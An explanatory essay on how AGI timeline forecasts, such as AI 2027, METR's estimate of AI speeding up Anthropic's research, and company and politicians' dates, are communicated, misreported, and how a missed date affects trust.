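- The scenario had the best AI scoring 85% on a test of software engineering, SWE-bench Verified, by the middle of 2025. The real figure was 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annual revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.
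- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion by October, four months later than a leading company's did in the story.
- AI was speeding up AI research by less than the scenario implied, mainly because the authors now thought they had overestimated the effect in early 2025.

They graded their own predictions, but they published every prediction and result in a spreadsheet. They also didn't use scoring methods that would have made them look better. Averaging all the individual predictions, instead of averaging by category, would have given 75%, and taking the median would have given 84%.

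In the scenario, coding is fully automated at about the start of 2027 and superintelligence arrives at about the end of that year, 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, those periods stretch to about 32 and 51 months, so the same events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, and adjusting for that gave them mid-2028 to mid-2030. In July 2026 they added a note that newer data put the pace nearer 75%.

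Meanwhile their forecasts were moving earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An Automated Coder is an AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The main evidence came from METR, an independent group that measures the length of the coding tasks AI systems can complete. The forecasters now thought this length was doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered the task length he required of an Automated Coder from three years of human work to one.

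*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added a method based on how much AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making them twice as fast, and that the extra speed (the part above 1) was doubling every five months. He thought an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The extra speed would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings. That is about 21 months, giving a date of May 2028. His overall median was earlier, in November 2027.

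All of these dates were very uncertain. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. Lifland's equivalent dates were June 2027 and October 2070. The authors also said their forecasts were conditional on AI development going as fast as technically feasible. They now judged actual progress to be at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

### METR's estimate of 5 November

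The largest change followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They were not paid by Anthropic, and they interviewed around fifteen employees and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

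METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It stressed that the estimate was uncertain and said it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The estimate rests largely on an index that combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or because its models were less tuned to the tests than its rivals' were.

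According to METR, faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" about 80%, but thought other factors had probably contributed to the initial speedup in late 2025.

Outsiders can't fully check any of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to disclose that evidence had been redacted and to share its overall conclusions. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so nobody knows how far it applies to messier work.

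AP (2026) simplified the finding on the day of publication, reporting that Anthropic was developing its AI "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". That is a reasonable summary for a news agency, but it leaves out the well-specified tasks and the range of 1.3 to 3. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Her subtitle states the assumption: "If acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year".

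### "2027 After All"

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project published its new forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update: Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*.

Lifland and colleagues reasoned that if Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, and AI accounts for about 80% of the increase, then AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. In the scenario, AI does not have that much effect until five months later. At the bottom of METR's range, where overall progress is only 1.3 times as fast, the same calculation gives AI a contribution of about 1.2. They then used several simple methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would follow. Most gave dates in 2027, and one gave mid-2028. Their main forecasting model, using the 1.7 figure, gave a median of February 2027.

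The size of the shift is a reason for caution about any of these dates. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. The authors called the new evidence "very unexpected" and offered only tentative explanations of why the model had been wrong. They also warned that they had published in a hurry and that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted any would overturn the main conclusions.

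In the text, all six authors forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would "likely" arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. The title omits both the assumption and the word "likely". "Looks like" suggests some doubt, but "will happen" is as definite as anything in the January headlines. "After all" is more awkward because it implies that the group had predicted 2027, abandoned the prediction, and then found it had been right, when the group had spent January explaining that it had never confidently predicted 2027.

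The missing assumption could matter a great deal. If the authors get the pause they are calling for, someone who remembers only the title will think their forecast failed. No journalist would be to blame, because the authors removed the condition themselves. Similarly, Sumner and colleagues found that university press offices often strengthened scientists' claims before reporters saw them.

The group's main forecasts since April 2025 look like this:

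| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Milestone | Kind of figure | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Authors of *AI 2027* | AGI | Mode | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI | Median | 2028 |
| April 2025 | Lifland | AGI | Median | 2031 |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo | AGI | Median | December 2030 |
| January 2026 | Lifland | AGI | Median | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Median | Mid-2028 |
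| April 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder | Median | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Median | November 2027 |
| August 2026 | Halstead | Automated Coder | Median | January 2029 |
| August 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder | Median | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | All six authors of the update | Superhuman AI Researcher | "Likely" | During 2027 |
| November 2026 | All six authors of the update | AGI (TED-AI) | Probability | 35–65% before 2028 |

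Readers could easily misread this table the way the newspapers misread the website, because its figures don't all measure the same thing. Kokotajlo's January figure, December 2030, is for AGI, while his April figure, the middle of 2028, is for an Automated Coder, which should come first. The difference between them is therefore not a change in one forecast over three months. His median for an Automated Coder moved by about a year and a half. The November figures aren't medians. The fairest comparisons with the original 2027 are the April 2025 medians for AGI and the 35–65% in the last row. That range implies that at least some of the authors now think AGI is about as likely as not by the end of 2027, and in that respect they are more committed to the year than they were when they put it in the title.

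Not everyone who accepted METR's findings accepted the new date. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had already summarised the report in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement and the word "potential" makes the claim conditional. In a later post, *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worried that some people were beginning to treat superintelligence that year as the baseline rather than a possibility. He also gave advice that would suit a planning date. He wrote that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it depends on the crucial events happening in 2027 and has no fallback.

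The story reached the defence press the following day, 19 November, when Defense One published Croxton's (2026) *'I was seriously wrong'*. The headline went on to say that, according to experts, superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". This was more guarded than the forecasters' own title, because "as soon as" marks 2027 as the early end of a range and "may" allows that superintelligence might not arrive then. Readers who interpret "may" as Teigen and colleagues' participants did will still infer a substantial chance, which matches what the forecasters thought, at least for AGI. The headline is less accurate about the milestone, since the 35–65% applied to AI that matches top experts, and the AI Futures Project uses "superintelligence" for something well beyond that.

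Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, also disagreed with the group about the economics of the step from one milestone to the next. He had at first largely endorsed METR's findings but grew less comfortable with doing so as he thought about it. He argued that METR had studied how far AI was automating AI research, and that its report contained no evidence that an AI which excelled at such research would soon be as good at everything else. Progress might stall for lack of data from other fields. He also suspected that Anthropic had sped up partly because it had more computing power for experiments, as distinct from the training runs that METR had ruled out. Tadepalli had read the update closely enough to quote its 35–65% range, but in the next sentence he shortened it to a prediction of superintelligence in 2027.

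## How dates from AI companies reach governments

Governments also hear dates from the companies that build AI. Their executives can get meetings with ministers, and people assume these executives have inside knowledge. In 2025 Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI each attached a year to a very capable form of AI, without giving a probability. DeepMind's year was a planning assumption, Anthropic's was more or less a forecast, and OpenAI's was a target it had set itself. The president of the European Commission also named a year, based on what company executives had said.

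### DeepMind's 2030

On 2 April 2025, the day before *AI 2027* came out, Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 145-page paper on how it meant to keep AGI from doing severe harm. The paper defined AGI as a system at least as capable as 99% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) were "highly uncertain" about when powerful AI systems would arrive, but found it "plausible that they will be developed by 2030".

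DeepMind's researchers used the date to decide what to work on. Since AGI might be only five years away, they wanted safety measures that DeepMind could put in place at any moment, and they left out research that might take many years to produce results. They also looked no further than 2030 when they asked whether today's methods would keep producing better AI, partly because the field moves so fast that planning much further ahead is hard. They said they wanted to anticipate risks "even before they start to appear likely", which is the reasoning behind any planning date.

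The forecasts they reviewed would not have justified much confidence in 2030:

- Ajeya Cotra's 2022 forecast gave a 15% chance by 2030 of AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Her median was 2040.
- A 2021 estimate that ignored the details of AI and relied on broad historical comparisons gave AGI an 8% chance by 2036.
- AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047.
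- Users of the forecasting site Metaculus were far bolder about a narrower milestone. They gave an 80% chance that an AI would pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human, by 2029.

Some reporters kept the uncertainty. Axios headlined its article *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025), presenting the paper as a call to prepare, and wrote that AGI "could plausibly arrive by 2030". Fortune's headline began "Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030", but in the article Nolan (2025) wrote "could plausibly" in her first sentence and quoted "highly uncertain" near the end. Anyone who read the whole article would have seen that the date was uncertain, but many people see only the headline.

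Nolan also reported that Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder who co-wrote the paper, had a median estimate of 2028 for AGI, and that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, expected AGI in five to ten years. Those are sincere forecasts, and a reader who knew of them could reasonably suspect that some people at DeepMind thought 2030 more than plausible, though it was at the early end of Hassabis's range. The article also called DeepMind's "plausible" date a slightly longer timeline than those of rival companies, which compares a year DeepMind thought possible with years others expected. Newspapers made a similar mistake nine months later when they compared the *AI 2027* team's old mode with its new median.

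The Indian broadcaster NDTV also attributed a prediction to Google in its headline, *AI Could Achieve Human-Like Intelligence By 2030 And 'Destroy Mankind', Google Predicts*. The article opened by saying the paper "has predicted" that AGI "could arrive by as early as 2030" and "permanently destroy humanity". The last phrase comes from a passage in which Shah and colleagues explained what counts as severe harm and gave human extinction and similar disasters as the clearest examples.

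Headlines are short, so even a writer who knows the field well may drop the hedge. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, correctly described AGI by 2030 as "a possibility" in issue 407 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (Clark, 2025), but the issue's title included "DeepMind sees AGI by 2030".

The worst error was on a small news site whose editor credited ChatGPT with helping to write the article. *Google DeepMind Predicts AGI by 2030, Details Safety Plans in 145-Page Report* quoted Shah and colleagues as saying "We anticipate the development of an Exceptional AGI" before the end of the decade. The closest passage in their paper, in its discussion of timelines, only defines "short timelines" as the arrival of an Exceptional AGI before the decade ends. A person or a chatbot had turned that definition into a forecast and presented it as a quotation.

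### Anthropic's date grows firmer

People usually quote Anthropic's forecast from the summary on its website, where the company said it *expected* powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. The document it sent to the White House on 6 March 2025 was less definite about the year, and the essay the summary cites as its source was even less definite.

| Source | What it says about the date |
|---|---|
| *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (October 2024) | "could come as early as 2026", but "could take much longer" |
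| Submission to the White House (March 2025) | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" |
| Introduction to the same submission | "will be built during this Administration" |
| Summary on Anthropic's website | "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" |

In its submission, Anthropic (2025) gave late 2026 as the earliest date and allowed for all of 2027. Its summary presented late 2026 as the expected date, left out most of 2027, and credited this forecast to Amodei's essay. Anthropic itself strengthened the claim, with no journalist involved.

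The submission was also bold in saying, without a hedge, that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration". Donald Trump's term ends in January 2029. Greenblatt thought this wording implied a probability of perhaps 80% by then, but pointed out that someone could believe that and still give powerful AI only a 25% chance by early 2027. He noticed that Anthropic's other statements ranged from "could" to "expect", so he assumed the company meant about 50% for early 2027. His own estimate was 6%.

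Anthropic used "powerful AI" to mean systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work on their own for days or weeks. Greenblatt turned this definition into three tests. Such systems should be able to do virtually all AI research, virtually all the scientific research that people can do remotely at most companies, and the great majority of remote office jobs. He would count the forecast as clearly wrong if AI obviously could not do any of these by the start of July 2027.

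If powerful AI does not arrive on time, someone who had trusted Greenblatt and Anthropic equally should favour Greenblatt by 94 to 50, or a little less than two to one. If it does, the same person should favour Anthropic by more than eight to one. Greenblatt agreed that missing one prediction made at 50% confidence would not be damning, but he thought Anthropic should admit the miss openly. Amodei had said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Greenblatt believed this earlier prediction had already failed, although he called the situation complicated.

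As of December 2026, the forecast is unresolved. Greenblatt had suggested that for powerful AI to arrive in March 2027, AI would need to be making Anthropic's research engineers five times as productive by September 2026 and doing practically all of their work by December. He expected a speed-up of about 1.75 times by the end of the year. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers about twice as fast, which is much closer to Greenblatt's expectation than to Anthropic's.

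METR's November report gives Anthropic's forecast more support. The AI Futures Project calculated from it that AI alone was making the company's overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Greenblatt had guessed that even a tenfold speed-up in engineering might speed up overall progress by only about 70%, the same figure. Together, these estimates would put Anthropic ahead of the demanding timeline he had sketched. But his conversion was a rough guess from 2025, AI may now be helping with parts of research other than engineering, and METR's range was wide. It is too early to say whether Anthropic was right or wrong, and even AI that could do all AI research would have passed only the first of Greenblatt's tests.

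In the submission, Anthropic asked the government to test powerful models for threats to national security, tighten controls on chip exports and aim for 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027. It also asked that federal agencies find every task in which staff handle text, images, audio or video and start using AI for it. When the White House published its AI Action Plan that July, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* said that many of the plan's recommendations reflected the company's submission. It praised the plan's support for infrastructure, federal use of AI and safety testing, and called for strict export controls and transparency standards.

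The date may have had little to do with it. In February, before Anthropic wrote to the White House, Vice President JD Vance had told the Paris AI summit that the AI future would be won by building power plants and chip factories. Other groups were also giving the administration early dates. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Developing an AI Action Plan*, a set of proposals for the same plan, said that weaker forms of AGI were "now forecast to emerge as early as 2026". It meant systems that could replace much of the work people do at a computer, a lower bar than Anthropic's comparison with Nobel Prize winners. An official who read both documents could easily have missed this difference and thought the two organisations agreed about the year.

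### "Some expect" becomes "we expect"

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, also spoke at the Paris summit. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, she said, "Some expect models that will approach human reasoning within a year's time." She attributed the expectation to others without naming them.

By 20 May, von der Leyen was presenting the expectation as her own. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025), she argued for a more flexible EU budget and used AI as an example of how quickly circumstances change. When the EU negotiated its current budget, she said, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She continued, "Now we expect this to happen already next year."

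Her case for flexibility did not depend on the 2026 date being right. If the Commission's estimate could move by 24 years within a single budget period, that alone was a good reason not to commit nearly all the money in advance. A planning statement would have been much harder to attack. She could have said that the experts disagreed, that some expected dramatic change very soon, and that the budget should be able to cope if they were right.

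The two dates may also have been different kinds of estimate. "Around 2050" resembles a median from before the chatbot boom, such as Kokotajlo's in early 2020. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. "Next year" resembles the early end of a range, like Amodei's "as early as 2026". Expectations had certainly moved a long way, but some of the 24-year difference may come from comparing a middle estimate with an early one.

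Kris Shrishak, of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, was among those who wanted to know where the claim came from. The Commission disclosed its sources after a long process. On 10 November, the Irish council published an open letter to von der Leyen from AI scientists and other experts. According to the letter, reprinted in *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), she had relied on statements by Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The signatories called these "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* reported that they wanted her to retract the claim, check the marketing of AI products carefully and seek impartial scientific evidence.

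The letter's signatories also argued that relying on technology executives could undermine the Commission's ability to regulate AI companies, and that baseless hype was feeding a speculative bubble (The National, 2025). There were 73 signatories at first and more than 200 a week later.

Even a report on the complaint overstated her claim. MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) said she had claimed AI would "reach" human-level reasoning by the next year. Her word was "approach", which is too vague for any test to prove wrong. AI became much better at reasoning during 2026, which weakens the letter's charge that she was inaccurate. The objection to her sources still stands, because an official who gets a year right by trusting the people who sell the product hasn't learned which of their next claims to believe.

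She could have found other sources. *Beyond the AI Hype*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, used technical progress, investment and experts' shortening timelines to argue that AI could transform society "within years rather than decades". That evidence would have supported preparing soon, though not the date "next year".

### OpenAI's March 2028

In autumn 2025 OpenAI announced that it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was sharing its "internal goals and goal timelines". He warned that "we absolutely may be quite wrong about them", but said this was how OpenAI currently planned and organised its work.

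OpenAI's date is unusually clearly labelled as a target, yet it still confuses people. Greenblatt, who had just spent several thousand words working out what Anthropic meant, called it a "prediction/goal". He said it was unclear how far OpenAI was predicting and how far it was being ambitious, then wrote of its confidence in "this prediction". His uncertainty is understandable, because a company rarely organises its work around a goal it thinks hopeless. The date is therefore some evidence of what OpenAI thinks possible, but not of whether it puts the chance at 30% or 70%.

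In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, OpenAI said it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for a full automated researcher by March 2028. OpenAI itself judged whether it had met the first goal, and "intern" is vague enough to cover a wide range of abilities.

The most useful part of such an announcement for a government is the intention. A well-funded company is trying to automate the work of improving AI, and officials may want to have rules ready in case it succeeds on time. If OpenAI doesn't have an automated researcher by March 2028, people who remember the headline "OpenAI predicts" may mistake the missed goal for a failed forecast.

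### What politicians do with the dates

*AI 2027* reached senior politicians without help from any company. Axios reported that Vance had read it. His speech to the Paris summit, in which he said the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", came two months before the scenario was published, so it isn't evidence of what he thought of it. We also can't infer from his having read it whether he took 2027 as a forecast, or whether it influenced anything he did in office.

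British debates also show what legislators take from these sources. On 29 January 2026 the House of Lords discussed whether Britain should seek an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, shows that Lord Hunt of Kings Heath quoted Amodei's warning that humanity was "about to be handed almost unimaginable power", but gave no year. Lord Hunt thanked the campaign group ControlAI for its support, so Amodei's words reached ministers partly with the help of campaigners who want to stop what his company is building.

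Lord Tarassenko did give a rough date in the same debate, saying that general AGI was "likely to be attained by the next generation of frontier models". He was using a five-level scale devised at DeepMind, on which the first level is the ability of an unskilled person, and he meant the step from the first level to the second. Shah and colleagues were planning for the fourth in DeepMind's paper. A peer who knew only the term "AGI" might have thought that Tarassenko expected, within a model generation, what DeepMind found only plausible by 2030. When the paper came out, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute had complained that AGI was too loosely defined for scientific evaluation, and this exchange supports her.

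Five days later Lord Ranger of Northwood gave a much later date. According to Hansard for 3 February, he praised the government's "proportionate" approach to regulation, then told the Lords that "most experts predict this to happen between 2040 and 2045, if at all". He then turned to the "global battle" that small British AI firms were facing "right here, right now". The distant date suited his argument, as a near one had suited Anthropic's requests for electric power and for chip controls.

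Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, avoided the problem in a written answer that January. He said there was considerable debate and uncertainty about AGI, but that "the possibility of its development must be taken seriously" and Britain needed to be prepared. Because he named no year, nobody can fault him for getting it wrong, but his answer also gave officials no idea how soon they had to be ready.

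### Who gains from a near date

AI companies have reasons to want people to think AGI is close. Investors will pay more for a share of a company that may soon automate most office work, and customers may buy early for fear of falling behind. Governments may provide power, land and contracts. In its submission, Anthropic lists US government agencies among its customers and asks the government to use AI wherever its staff process information. This would benefit Anthropic, though the company may also sincerely believe it would be good for America.

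*AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) argues that such claims are already costing taxpayers money. It cites the Commission's plan to make Europe a leader in AI, which says the next generation of models should bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence", and the EU's wish to triple its data-centre capacity within five to seven years. It also cites the Commission's own generative AI project, which will cost about €7 million over three years and runs on existing cloud contracts. The Commission paid Amazon and Microsoft nearly €200 million under those contracts between 2020 and 2024.

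The Commission had spent most of that money before von der Leyen gave her date, so the date can't have caused that spending. A government might also want more data centres for ordinary commercial reasons. Shrishak and Birhane do show convincingly that the Commission uses the language of imminent AGI in official plans, and that some of the people who supplied the language stand to profit from those plans.

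One way to tell whether a date is only a sales pitch is to see if it keeps moving. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* suspected technology executives of always saying the breakthrough is the same number of years away, as Elon Musk did with self-driving cars, which he promised within about a year almost every year from 2015 to 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI have not followed that pattern so far. Clark confirmed in September 2025 that Anthropic still held roughly the view it had given the White House in March, and OpenAI still had its target of March 2028 nearly a year after announcing it. The commenter's suspicion will be much better supported if Anthropic starts talking about 2029 next summer without admitting that it was wrong.

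Near dates can be bad for business too, because they invite regulation. *Policy on AI Exponential* (2026), an essay setting out the case for Anthropic's policies, argues that "now the risks are clearly here" and calls for binding rules like those for cars, aeroplanes and drugs. A cynic could see self-interest even in this, since a large company may cope with regulation more easily than its smaller rivals do. But almost any statement a company makes about AGI can be explained that way, so the explanation doesn't help anyone decide whether the statement is true.

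Officials can learn more by asking whether people without a stake in the companies agree. Greenblatt thought Anthropic's date was very unlikely to be right, but he thought powerful AI was more likely than not within ten years and said that society was "massively underpreparing" for it. METR's independent assessment also found a sharp acceleration at Anthropic. In December 2026, a minister could therefore argue for preparation without quoting any company's chief executive.

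Advocates who want AI slowed down have to use some of the same dates as the companies that want to sell it. Von der Leyen repeated the executives' timeline to argue for a flexible budget, and her argument did not depend on the prospect of catastrophe. If the public comes to see 2026 or 2027 as a marketing slogan, people who named those years as a warning will have trouble explaining that they meant something else.

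## What a missed date does to trust

Someone who thinks an adviser predicted AGI for 2027, and then sees 2027 end without it, has good reason to trust her less. How much less depends mainly on the probability he thinks she gave. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence, shows how far his trust should fall. Few people would do the calculation, but their reactions can be compared with its result.

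### The arithmetic of a quiet year

Suppose a member of the public hears the adviser from the parliamentary committee and can't tell whether she is informed or an alarmist. If she is informed, the probability she gives is the right one. If she is an alarmist, her warnings carry no information, and AGI has a 2% chance of arriving that year whatever she says. He thinks the two equally likely, so his trust in her, meaning his probability that she is informed, starts at 50%.

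To keep the numbers round, let her say that AGI has a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. The year ends without it. If she is informed, there was an 80% chance of that happening, and if she is an alarmist, there was a 98% chance. His trust in her should now be:

0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.98) = 45%

A quiet year was almost equally likely in both cases, so he learns little about her from it. But suppose he knows her only from the headline "Human-level AI will arrive by 2027" and thinks she gave a 90% chance. If she were informed, a quiet year would then have had only a 10% chance, so his trust in her falls to 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.98), or 9%.

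| Chance he thinks she gave | His trust after a quiet year | His trust if AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45% | 91% |
| 33% | 41% | 94% |
| 50% | 34% | 96% |
| 90% | 9% | 98% |

The exaggerated headline leaves the listener's trust in the speaker only seven points higher than her real statement would have if AGI arrives, but 36 points lower if it doesn't. When an informed speaker says 20% and her audience hears 20%, she can expect their trust to rise slightly on average, from 50% to 54%, because a one-in-five chance of a large gain outweighs a four-in-five chance of a small loss. If they hear 90%, their trust falls to 27% on average. A speaker who lets an exaggerated headline stand because it gets attention can therefore expect to lose much of her audience's trust.

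The 33% row is there because the Illinois volunteers typically took "unlikely" to mean about one in three. She loses only four points from that misunderstanding, and nearly all the damage comes from treating a possibility as a prediction.

Even modest claims reduce trust if they keep failing. After four separate 20% claims and four years without AGI, his trust falls to about 31%. It would take about eleven such misses to reduce it as much as one miss at 90%. The claims have to be separate, so four newspapers reporting the same forecast for 2027 count as one claim. A speaker who gives 20% for 2027, and then 20% for 2028 after 2027 passes without AGI, has made two.

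The psychologist Philip Tetlock, known for testing the accuracy of expert predictions, described this kind of erosion in March 2020, during the first weeks of the Covid-19 lockdowns. In Conversations with Tyler's *Philip E. Tetlock on Forecasting and Foraging as a Fox (Ep. 93)* (2020), the economist Tyler Cowen asked him whether the world would have been better off with a few more people insisting on the danger of a pandemic, even if they were usually wrong. Tetlock said that epidemiologists could have been induced to inflate their probabilities, but that if they had given a 30%, 40% or 50% chance each year of a virus leaping into humans, they would have seemed to be crying wolf when nothing happened. Under the assumptions above, five quiet years would reduce trust to 8% if the yearly forecast was 40%, and to 46% if it was 5%. An epidemiologist who gave the lower figure would therefore still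 have had an audience in 2020.

These results depend on some strong assumptions. The example allows only two kinds of speaker, while many real experts are well informed and also too confident. A listener who considered that possibility might discount the adviser's numbers but still take her arguments seriously. The results also depend on the 2% chance the listener gives AGI if the speaker is an alarmist. If he put that chance at 10%, AGI's arrival would raise his trust to 67% instead of 91%. The example also assumes that he learns nothing else during the year and has no doubt about whether AGI has arrived.

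### The wrong side of maybe

Many people use a much cruder rule than Bayes', treating any forecast above 50% as a "yes" and any below it as a "no", then marking it right or wrong. Tetlock called this the wrong-side-of-maybe fallacy. Brogan (2022), in *Wrong-Side-of-Maybe Fallacy, Load Theory, Luxury Beliefs, & More*, illustrates it with a 70% chance of rain. If the day stays dry, people say the forecaster was wrong, although three in ten such days should be dry.

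A single outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecaster gave 0% or 100%, a guest explains in Metacast's *How to Forecast the Future*. In other cases, being right or wrong is "a matter of degree", Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton (*Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*). A good forecaster gives higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't, and it takes many forecasts to see whether she does. In the same interview, Tetlock said the media flock to pundits who project confidence and can build a powerful story around it. Those pundits also have the most to lose when the year they named passes without the event they predicted.

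The crude rule, which judges a forecast only by which side of 50% it was on, should help someone who names a planning date. The adviser gave AGI a 20% chance and it didn't arrive, so under this rule she was right. The rule hurts her only when people think she gave more than 50%. A headline that omits her condition can lead people to think so, and to judge her wrong for a forecast she didn't make.

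The forecast by Lifland and colleagues will be hard to judge for anyone who thinks this way. They gave a 35–65% chance of AI that matches top experts before 2028, a range centered on even odds. If 2027 ends without such AI, a critic who remembers the upper end will say they were wrong, and a supporter who remembers the lower end will say they were right. Bayes' rule gives a smaller difference. A listener whose trust in a forecaster started at 50% should lower it to 40% if the forecaster said 35%, and to 26% if the forecaster said 65%.

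Judging a forecast by its outcome can also distract people from asking whether it was sensible at the time. In 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but it turned out to have none. Discussing the case in *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Dan Gardner argue that people faced with the difficult question "Was the judgement reasonable?" answer the easier one, "Was it correct?", and sincerely believe they have answered the first (reprinted in Econlib, 2015). The political scientist Robert Jervis, who studied the agencies' failure, concluded that their judgement had been both reasonable and wrong.

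Jervis did not excuse the agencies, though, and found that some of their errors were correctable. A forecaster who misses 2027 should expect the same treatment. Saying that she only gave a probability won't be enough, because she may have estimated it carelessly. Her critics will need to show what she could have known and didn't take into account. Lifland and Kokotajlo did some of this for their own forecasts when they graded *AI 2027*.

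### What happens to credibility in experiments

In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark tested how people react when an expert's forecast seems to fail. In each of three online experiments, an expert said that something was unlikely and it then happened. In the first, 291 people read a volcanologist's forecast of how likely lava from an erupting volcano was to travel 3.5 kilometres. The forecast said "unlikely", "20% likelihood", or both, in either order. Participants rated how knowledgeable the expert seemed and how far they trusted the information, then rated the expert again after learning that the lava had gone further than 3.5 kilometres.

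The volcanologist lost credibility with every wording, most with "unlikely" alone, less when a number followed the word, and least with the number alone. The other two experiments, with 243 and 246 people, used floods and forest fires. A range of 10–30% protected the expert's credibility as well as a single figure of 20%, and narrowing the range to 15–25% made no significant difference.

This is the reverse of a missed AGI date. It shows what might happen to a sceptic who calls AGI in 2027 unlikely and then sees it arrive, and she would do better to say "5%". The same three researchers had tested a closer comparison the year before, in *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty*, where something called "likely" fails to happen. Numbers helped only when the probability was low, so someone who has confidently predicted an event gets no protection from having given a percentage.

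In *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, Collins and Mandel (2019) tested every combination of forecast and outcome, first with 258 people and then with 601. Participants imagined asking a financial adviser about a company's shares. The adviser said a large rise was "likely" or "unlikely", or gave a high or low percentage chance of one. Participants then read that they had acted on the forecast and that the shares had risen or fallen. They judged how accurate the adviser was, how much credit or blame the adviser deserved, and how much they would trust the adviser in future.

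As one would expect, the outcome mattered a great deal. In the smaller experiment the average credibility score was 7.0 when the forecast had pointed the right way and 3.9 when it hadn't. The wording made no difference to high-probability forecasts, but it did to low ones:

- When the shares rose against the odds, an adviser who had given a number kept more credibility than one who had said "unlikely", as in the volcano experiment.
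- When the shares did not rise, the adviser who had said "unlikely" gained more than the one who had given a number.

These results suggest that if 2027 ends without AGI, people's opinion of our adviser will depend on which version of her statement they heard. People who heard her tell the committee that AGI was unlikely may think better of her. Those who heard only "20%" will probably change their opinion less. Those who saw the headline will think she said "likely", so her original wording won't help her with them. The word "unlikely" would help her most, provided that people had understood it, but participants in the larger experiment thought on average that it meant a 48% chance, and they disagreed widely.

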